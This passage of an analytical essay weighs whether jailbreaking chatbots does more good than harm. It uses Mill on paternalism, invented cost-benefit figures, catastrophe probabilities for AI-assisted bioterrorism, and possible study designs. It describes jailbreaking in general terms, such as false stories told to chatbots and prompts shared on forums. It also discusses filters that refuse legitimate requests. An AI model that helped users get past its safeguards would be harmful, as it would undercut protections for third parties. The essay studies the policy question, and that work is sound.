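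Some of the firm limits go beyond what Mill would allow. In 2025, OpenAI put a request for self-harm instructions and a request for help with violence under one heading, "harmful instructions." It acknowledged that in such requests, empowering the user conflicts directly with preventing harm. Mill would separate the two, because only the second threatens someone else. Grouping them is easier to defend if most people who ask how to harm themselves are in a crisis, because even a soft paternalist would then want to stop them for a while.

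If OpenAI followed its own principles perfectly, autonomy would be a poor reason to jailbreak ChatGPT, because users could get most things that affect only themselves by asking. They can't yet, because OpenAI admits that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec, and it still hasn't launched the adult mode it promised in 2025. Constantin reports that the company is asking the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, which is part of what Albert wanted, though OpenAI will still make the final decision.

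### A benefit, a value or a right?

People who defend jailbreaking by appealing to freedom may mean that free choice makes people better off, that it is valuable in itself, or that it is a right. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) distinguishes the practical objection that paternalism does more harm than good in the long run from the objection that it violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Dworkin finds both ways of thinking in Mill.

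Mill's practical argument is that people know their own circumstances best and care about them most, while officials have to rely on general assumptions, which they can easily misapply to a particular case. A chatbot filter can fail in the same way, by blocking a nurse's question as if it came from a poisoner. But critics have long doubted that people are such good judges of their own interests. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart complained that Mill gave everyone the psychology of a middle-aged man who knows what he wants. Mill himself made an exception for people who try to make an irrevocable decision now about what will be best for them in the distant future.

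If free choice matters only because it makes people better off, a cost-benefit analysis doesn't need to count it separately. The analysis already includes the user's enjoyment and the time he saves, so adding a bonus for freedom would count the same benefit twice. His choice is still evidence of how much he benefits, because if he spends an hour getting past a refusal, he presumably expects the answer to be worth the time, though he may be wrong.

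Other people think that choosing for oneself is good even when the choice is foolish. Mill wrote that a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself. On this view, autonomy should be counted as a separate benefit, and someone has to decide how much it is worth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses with 10,000 competent adults a year. This prevents three poisonings but causes one, because somebody guesses a dose wrong. If each poisoning counts as a loss of $100,000, the refusals save $200,000, ignoring any other value the answers had. If each lost choice counts as a loss of $5, the savings fall by $50,000, and the refusals still do more good than harm. At $50 each, the lost choices total $500,000, and the refusals do more harm than good. Nobody knows how to measure what a lost choice is actually worth.

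Autonomy can count against jailbreaking, although people usually cite it as a defence. An evaluator who values autonomy has to count everyone's. If 1,000 people jailbreak a chatbot and the company responds with a filter that blocks 5,000 harmless requests from other users, jailbreaking may have reduced free choice overall. The victim of a fake sexual image also loses some control over her own life.

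The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that many followers of Immanuel Kant would never let us override an adult's choice for her own good, however mistaken the choice is. An evaluator who agrees has to exclude any policy that violates the right to make such choices before comparing the harms and benefits of the rest, rather than count the violation as one more harm to be weighed.

Such a right would rule out fewer policies than jailbreakers might hope. It could prevent a law that punished adults for reading erotica, but a right to be left alone doesn't oblige OpenAI to write any. Kant's followers also object strongly to lying, and many jailbreaks depend on a false story. It may not be possible to wrong a chatbot by lying to it, but the company behind it has asked its users not to deceive it. The objection to lying applies more strongly to companies that mislead their users, as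 Anthropic did when it hid one of Fable 5's restrictions.

These views differ most in practice over harm that people do to themselves. If an adult jailbreaks a chatbot for information about a drug, understands the risk and gets hurt, an evaluator who cares only about welfare counts the whole injury as a harm. An evaluator who believes in a right to take such risks might leave the injury out when deciding whether to restrict him. Both would count an injury to a child or to someone in crisis.

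## Can the costs and benefits be added up?

In principle, everything that jailbreaking does for people and to them fits into one sum:

net effect = users' benefits + improvements to later models − marginal harm to others − marginal harm to users − spillovers

A positive result means jailbreaking does more good than harm. Each term is the difference between a world with widespread jailbreaking and a baseline, so an evaluator has to choose the baseline before measuring anything.

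The benefit to jailbreakers is what they gain over their best alternative, including any fun, minus the time they spend and the risk to their accounts. An evaluator also has to decide which gains to count. If a fraudster uses a jailbroken chatbot to steal $300, counting his gain would cancel out his victim's loss and make the theft look harmless, so it makes more sense to leave out the proceeds of crime.

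Improvements to later models are easy to count twice. Suppose a company learns from jailbreakers how to block a trick, and fraudsters then steal $1 million less. Without jailbreaking, that money would not have been at risk, so the fix only reduces the harm that jailbreaking does, and the harm term is already $1 million lower because of it. The improvements term should include only other kinds of gains, such as a new filter design that blocks fewer harmless requests.

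For marginal harm to others, an evaluator could borrow a method from Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They split the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack into four factors:

damage = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per successful attack

Some researchers estimate the damage once without AI and once with it, and the difference is what AI adds. To find what jailbreaking adds, one would compare chatbots whose safeguards can fail with chatbots whose safeguards always work. Total damage is the product of four factors, so if jailbreaking raised each by 10 percent, the total would rise by about 46 percent.

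The companion paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the researchers estimate the damage without AI from past rates of attack, case studies and experts. An evaluator of jailbreaking has no comparable past data, because there has never been a period with popular chatbots and no jailbreaking.

Marginal harm to users covers injuries such as a poisoning after a wrong answer about doses, though an evaluator who believes people have a right to take risks may exclude some of these. Spillovers are losses to other people, mainly from stricter filters, closer monitoring and higher running costs.

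### A year with 100 million jailbreaks

All the numbers in this example are invented. Users jailbreak chatbots 100 million times in a year, and each jailbreak is worth an average of $1 to the user, for a total benefit of $100 million. One in 100,000 jailbreaks causes $20,000 of harm that would not otherwise have happened, so 1,000 jailbreaks cause $20 million of harm in total. If the other terms are zero, the net effect is +$80 million.

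This result assumes a baseline in which filters are as strict as today's and nobody can get past them. Other baselines give different results for the same year of jailbreaking (again with invented numbers, in millions of dollars):

| Baseline | Users' benefits | Harm to others | Spillovers | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's filters, but unbreakable | +100 | −20 | 0 | +80 |
| Nobody tries, so companies loosen their filters | +10 | −20 | −30 | −40 |
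| No restrictions | −15 | +60 | −30 | +15 |

If companies would loosen their filters once people stopped jailbreaking, then jailbreaking is worth only $10 million to jailbreakers, and the stricter filters it causes cost other users $30 million. The net effect becomes negative, even though people aren't jailbreaking more or doing anything worse.

Compared with a world without restrictions, jailbreakers lose $15 million worth of time, but the refusals that stop lazy attackers prevent $60 million of harm. The last row therefore mostly measures whether restrictions that can be bypassed are better than none, rather than whether people should jailbreak.

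Researchers had a similar problem with open-weight models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams and disinformation. Most of the studies did not clearly assess how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models or existing tools such as web search. Kapoor and colleagues think the debate over open models became so heated partly because the studies examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

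### One catastrophe against $80 million

The example so far leaves out tail risk, the risk of a very unlikely event whose damage is so large that it can dominate an average. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. To find the average yearly cost, one multiplies that figure by the chance that jailbreaking adds. The practice breaks even when this cost equals the $80 million that it otherwise gains:

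break-even chance = $80 million ÷ $100 billion = 0.08 percent a year

If jailbreaking adds 0.01 percentage points to the annual chance of a catastrophe, the average cost is $10 million and the net benefit is $70 million. If it adds 1 percentage point, the average cost is $1 billion and the net loss is $920 million.

An evaluator who doesn't know the chance can't use only the most likely value. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 percent probability that it is 0.01 percent and a 10 percent probability that it is 1 percent. Jailbreaking then probably does more good than harm, but its average effect is 0.9 × $70 million − 0.1 × $920 million, a loss of $29 million. The legal scholar Farber (2014) warns government agencies about this mistake in *Breaking Bad?*. It isn't enough to ask whether the harm is more likely than not to exceed the break-even point when there is a small chance that it is far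 above that point.

It is tempting to reply that people have been jailbreaking chatbots for years without a catastrophe. But a few quiet years say very little about rare events. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive a formula for small medical trials in which no patient has suffered a particular side effect. If an event has not happened in *n* independent trials, the highest probability that the data leave open, at 95 percent confidence, is

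1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

By this calculation, three years without a catastrophe exclude only yearly chances above 63 percent, so the record can't rule out either 0.01 or 1 percent. For the four years since ChatGPT came out, the limit is 53 percent. Excluding chances above 0.08 percent would take about 3,700 years without a catastrophe. Even that assumes the chance is the same every year, although the models of 2026 can do far more than those of 2023.

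Adding other knowledge gives a more useful estimate, but the estimate then depends heavily on that knowledge. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how to combine a starting estimate with a record that contains no events. Suppose an expert starts with a chance of one in 1,000 a year and trusts it as much as 1,000 years of records. Three years without an event lower her estimate only to one in 1,003. Another expert who started at one in 100,000 would change his estimate just as little, so the two would still disagree about whether the benefits of jailbreaking outweigh its harms.

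An evaluator also shouldn't put the 63 percent into the sum just to be cautious. Winkler and his co-authors became interested in this problem when Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder. Nobody had seen a false positive in about 13,000 tests. A deliberately high estimate of the false-positive rate made her about a third as likely to have the disorder as their best estimate did, so the cautious estimate understated her risk. They recommend using everything one knows and reporting the whole range of uncertainty.

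### What experts think the chance is

The best-studied catastrophe is an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 47 experts in biosecurity or virology and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. They asked for the probability that such an epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage in 2028. The median answer was 0.3 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range.

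The same people had overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. After they learned the results, their median risk estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That drop of 0.1 percentage points is larger than the 0.08 percent on which the result of the invented example depends. Their estimates also cover every human cause, including laboratory accidents and attackers who never use a chatbot, and nobody asked them how much of the risk came from jailbreaking.

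An earlier survey came closer to that question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3 percent. The estimate rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, then fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also adopted measures against jailbreaking and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Together, these precautions lower the estimate by 0.85 percentage points, over ten times the break-even figure in the example. But we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from preventing jailbreaks and how much from DNA screening. The scenario also assumes that AI helps novices far more than it did in Hong's trial.

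In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) modeled attacks by individuals or very small groups. He multiplied the number of people with suitable training by the shares who could make a virus, would try, would escape detection and would start an epidemic. He estimated that the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack. His 90 percent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 percent. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model estimated a smaller rise, from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

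If jailbreaking accounted for a tenth of the increase that Righetti estimates, it would add 0.085 percentage points, slightly more than the break-even chance. It could easily account for less, since some attackers would use an open-weight model and chatbots may not refuse some dangerous requests in the first place.

Righetti puts the average added damage at about $100 billion a year, but a single epidemic would cost far more. In his model, an epidemic kills about 2.5 million people on average, which amounts to about $20 trillion at the roughly $8 million per death that his figures imply. If the catastrophe in the example cost that much instead of $100 billion, the break-even chance would fall from 0.08 to 0.0004 percent a year, or one in 250,000. The choice of catastrophe therefore matters as much as its probability, and a model of one kind of attack leaves out all the others.

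### Intentions, outcomes and missing prices

Even without catastrophes, the ordinary costs and benefits are hard to measure, partly because nobody can reliably tell jailbreakers' intentions from what they write. When malice is rare, a small error rate can greatly distort the total. Suppose an evaluator reads all 100 million jailbreaks in the example and recognizes every harmful one, but misclassifies one in 1,000 harmless ones as harmful. She will count about 101,000 harmful jailbreaks instead of 1,000. At $20,000 of harm each, she will conclude that jailbreaking does a net $1.9 billion of harm, when it actually does a net $80 million of good.

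Outcomes are even harder to observe. A user may end a conversation about break-ins because he is bored or because he is ready to commit one, and the company sees the same log in both cases. Only the company has that log, and the police or the bank may be the only ones who know about the crime, so somebody would have to match the log to the crime.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, by which time the companies had newer models. Experts' forecasts also go out of date quickly. Most participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that gaps in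 biological data and the role of hands-on skill make it hard to set a credible baseline or track how AI changes it.

Even an evaluator who had all the facts would still need to put prices on the harms and benefits. Governments already put a price on small risks of death. The legal scholar Sunstein (2014) explains in *The Limits of Quantification* that if people will pay $90 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, an agency can value each death it prevents at $9 million. An evaluator could price fatal poisonings in roughly the same way. Privacy and dignity are much harder to price. People might not know what they would pay for them, and the amount may be a poor guide to how much they matter. Some people also object to treating dignity as equivalent to any sum of money.

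Farber describes an agency's analysis of US rules against sexual abuse in prisons, which valued the rape of an adult prisoner at $310,000 or $480,000 and some kinds of sexual touching by staff at $600. He sees no particular reason to trust the figures for rape. Someone pricing a fake sexual image of a real person could defend almost any figure between $600 and $310,000. If jailbreaking added 1,000 such images to the example, the net effect would be about +$79 million at the lower price and −$230 million at the higher one.

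### Before and after a repair

Companies often fix a flaw on a particular day, so researchers could compare what happens before and after. When a popular jailbreak stops working, any fall in fraud or harassment is an estimate of the marginal harm to others, and any rise in refusals of ordinary requests is an estimate of the spillover.

The value of the comparison depends on which outcome researchers measure. Creo and colleagues made a comparison of this kind when they found a drop in toxic replies in June 2023, but they measured the chatbot's language, not whether anyone was hurt. Crime statistics would be more relevant, but the effect might be too small to detect in them. In the invented example, jailbreaks cause about 83 harmful acts a month worldwide. A repair that prevented half of these would remove about 42 crimes a month from a total that varies by far more than that.

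Other changes could distort the result, such as a model update released on the same day as the repair. A company may also repair the flaw just after an unusual burst of attacks, which would probably have died down anyway, so the repair would look more effective than it was. If jailbreakers switch to another trick or another company's chatbot, harm from the first company's chatbot will fall while the total stays the same.

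### Introducing a filter in stages

A company could learn more by giving a new filter to some randomly chosen accounts a few months before the rest. The groups would otherwise be alike, so later differences between them would probably be due to the filter. The company could count refusals of legitimate requests to estimate spillovers. It could also ask jailbreakers in both groups what they did next and how long it took, to help estimate what a jailbreak is worth to them compared with the alternative.

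The design works less well for harm to others. A jailbreaker whose account has the new filter can open another account or use a friend's. He may also learn from forums which accounts still have the old filter. The difference between the groups would then be too small, and the filter would seem less effective than it is. A company could reduce this problem by introducing the filter country by country, but countries differ in many other ways.

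Jailbreakers are also a minority. If one user in 50 jailbreaks and the filter affects nobody else, the average difference between users with and without the filter is a fiftieth of the filter's effect on a jailbreaker. Measuring the effect equally well would therefore take roughly 2,500 times as many users as a trial of jailbreakers alone. The largest chatbots have enough users for this, but a trial would be too short to measure any effect on catastrophes. Researchers who expect the filter to prevent serious injuries would also have to justify withholding it from half the accounts.

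### Following people who agree to it

Researchers could pay volunteers to share their conversations and report what came of them. This would be the best way to estimate the benefits to users, because a novelist, for example, can say whether she used a scene the chatbot wrote and what she would have done without it. With care, they could also look for harm to users, such as lost sleep or bad medical decisions.

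Hong and colleagues showed that such close observation is possible, at least in a laboratory. They lent participants laptops and recorded their searches and chats. Even so, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions, and four members of the group without AI later admitted to sometimes using it to study. Volunteers who use their own phones at home would be much harder to follow.

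People planning a crime won't volunteer, and others may behave better than usual because someone is watching. Such a study would therefore tend to overstate the good and understate the harm. It could also be too small to rule out rare but serious harm. Suppose that 3,000 volunteers make ten jailbreaks each and none of the 30,000 hurts anybody. When an event never occurs in a large number of trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate is about three divided by the number of trials, so the true rate could still be one in 10,000. In the invented example, that rate would mean $200 million of harm and turn a net benefit of $80 million into a net loss of $100 million. The real upper limit would be even higher, because ten jailbreaks by the same person are not ten independent trials.

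### Letting outsiders see the logs

If companies gave independent researchers access to their data, with names removed, the researchers could draw a random sample of conversations and sort the successful jailbreaks by purpose. This would give a better count of jailbreaks than any other design. The researchers could also read the companies' repair records to see which improvements came from jailbreakers and which the companies' own staff would have made anyway. Reading those records is probably the only way to estimate the improvements term.

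The logs would still not record what users did afterwards, and people reading them would disagree about users' purposes, as the labellers of the Korean conversations did. Random samples also contain few rare events. In the example, a sample of 100,000 jailbreaks would include one harmful jailbreak on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none.

Researchers could get around this by starting with the harm. They could take 1,000 solved frauds, ask the chatbot companies whether the fraudsters had accounts, and check how many had jailbroken a chatbot while preparing the crime. They would then compare the fraudsters with similar people who had committed no fraud. Epidemiologists study the causes of rare diseases this way. But the police mostly catch careless criminals, who may jailbreak more or less than those who aren't caught. Fraudsters may also jailbreak more because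 they are fraudsters, in which case researchers would wrongly attribute to the chatbot crimes that would have happened without it.

Any such project would have to protect the privacy of millions of users who never agreed to it. A company could also bias the results by choosing which logs to release, so the researchers would need to draw the sample themselves.

### How others deal with hidden harm

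Jailbreaking is hard to study because people hide what they do and the worst outcomes are rare. Researchers who study drugs and security have the same problems, though they usually have better evidence.

Doctors and patients report drug side effects voluntarily, so the number of reports depends on who bothers to write. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance that advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. If nobody in the trials had the side effect, drug safety experts instead divide three by the number of people studied to get an upper limit on its rate. This limit can make the side effect look more common than it is, but it is based on a known number of patients. The attacks that Anthropic chooses to publish likewise shouldn't be used to estimate how common such attacks are.

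When someone claims that a treatment caused no serious harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. Nobody who calls jailbreaking harmless could answer those questions well. Someone who commits a crime with a jailbroken chatbot also has much more reason to hide it than a patient has to hide a side effect from a doctor.

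Illegal drugs are a closer comparison, because users hide what they take. But without depending on anyone's honesty, researchers can measure traces of drugs in sewage, and coroners can test the bodies of people who may have died of an overdose. No comparable test can show that a fraudster wrote his messages with a jailbroken chatbot, so policies on jailbreaking have to rely on weaker evidence than policies on heroin.

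Security analysts deal with people who hide and adapt. Murray and colleagues wrote nine scenarios for cyberattacks and asked nine security experts to estimate how AI would change the numbers in one of them. For the other eight, they used language models in place of experts. AI increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks and the damage than about the chances of success. Those three quantities depend most on hidden behaviour, so the companies' logs would help most in estimating them. Murray and colleagues publish their figures so that others can pinpoint where they disagree, but advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

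Analysts of terrorism have even less data. Righetti notes that two experts on nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, nevertheless argues that officials should treat terrorism much like other hazards and not let fear overwhelm their analysis. That is good advice for judging jailbreaks too, since a chatbot's bioweapon plan can seem more vivid than 10,000 biology students whose questions were blocked. But officials know how dangerous most other hazards are, such as car crashes, because accidents are common enough to count, and they lack comparable data on bioterrorism.

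### Separate verdicts for separate requests

An evaluator could judge each type of request separately instead of seeking a single total. In *Are large language models worth it?*, the security researcher Carlini (2025), who works at Anthropic, compares language models with other tools. He would never restrict hammers, but he doesn't think people should be free to enrich uranium in their garages, because the possible harm is too great. He says language models still feel like tools to him, but that it would be irresponsible to promise never to class them with weapons.

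One could apply the comparison within a single chatbot. Getting past a refusal to write a love scene would be like having a hammer, and getting past a refusal to help with a virus would be like having uranium. Judging them separately avoids having to weigh the value of love scenes against the harm of an epidemic. Anthropic already asks Claude to judge requests individually. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for the model to weigh the probability of harm, given the plausible reasons behind a request, against benefits such as educational, creative or emotional value.

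But a single jailbreak can work across these types. A user who perfects a prompt for erotica and posts it may also have given a poisoner a working method. When a forum decides whether to host the prompt, or a company decides whether to spend more on blocking it, that one decision affects both people who want a love scene and people who want a virus. Whoever makes it has to weigh those uses against each other, and separate verdicts on each type provide no way to do that.

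### Asking what would have to be true

When a cost or benefit has no reliable estimate, an evaluator can work out how large it would have to be to change the answer. Sunstein recommends this method, called break-even analysis, to government agencies. In 2014, the US Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, although it expected the rule to cost at least $200 million more than the benefits it could price. It cited other benefits that it could not price, such as sparing parents the anguish of running over their own child. Under Sunstein's approach, an agency would state how much such benefits must be worth to justify the rule, then use upper or lower limits and comparable cases to judge whether they are plausibly worth that much.

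The 0.08 percent in the invented example is a break-even figure of this kind. The method also works for a single safeguard. If a filter costs ordinary users $30 million a year, it pays for itself once it lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.03 percentage points. People who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe may still agree on whether the filter could plausibly lower it that much. If they don't, the evaluator can at least state the condition under which the filter would be worth having, which Sunstein calls conditional justification.

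Farber doubts that break-even analysis will improve decisions in the hard cases. People who can't estimate a risk may be no better at setting limits on it, and a precise threshold can make them overconfident. Officials failed to foresee that terrorists might use airliners as weapons or that a deep-water oil well might suffer a massive blowout. Each year without a disaster after a risky decision also makes the risk seem smaller. Break-even analysis doesn't estimate the risk itself, and for jailbreaking, the middle half of Parry's forecasts runs from far below the 0.08 percent threshold to far above it. We would still have to work out how much of that risk jailbreaking adds.

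### Safety first

A third approach, precaution, is to treat a kind of jailbreaking as unacceptable if it could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe, and to relax only when there is good evidence that it doesn't. Supporters don't need to know whether the added chance of catastrophe is 0.01 or 1 percent. They can argue that an epidemic is a much worse loss than a refused request because it can't be undone, while a student whose request is refused can look elsewhere.

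However, if thousands of years without a catastrophe would not be enough evidence for a company to relax its precautions, nobody could ever supply enough. Precautions can also be dangerous. A filter that stops a poisoner may also stop a public health researcher during an outbreak, and one that stops a hacker may also stop the engineer who is repairing the flaw. Anyone who considers only the catastrophes that jailbreaks might cause will overlook the risk that a refusal blocks work that could prevent one.

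Carlini writes down in advance what would change his mind, a habit that could limit how far precaution goes. For example, he might support the wide release of open models as long as they can't easily help someone produce something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. A company could likewise announce that it will narrow its biology filter if a trial shows that jailbroken models give novices little extra help, and widen it if the help is large. Critics could then hold the company to it. But the company would have to choose the test and the threshold before seeing the results, and the threshold for "little extra help" depends on how much risk people are willing to accept in exchange for fewer refusals.
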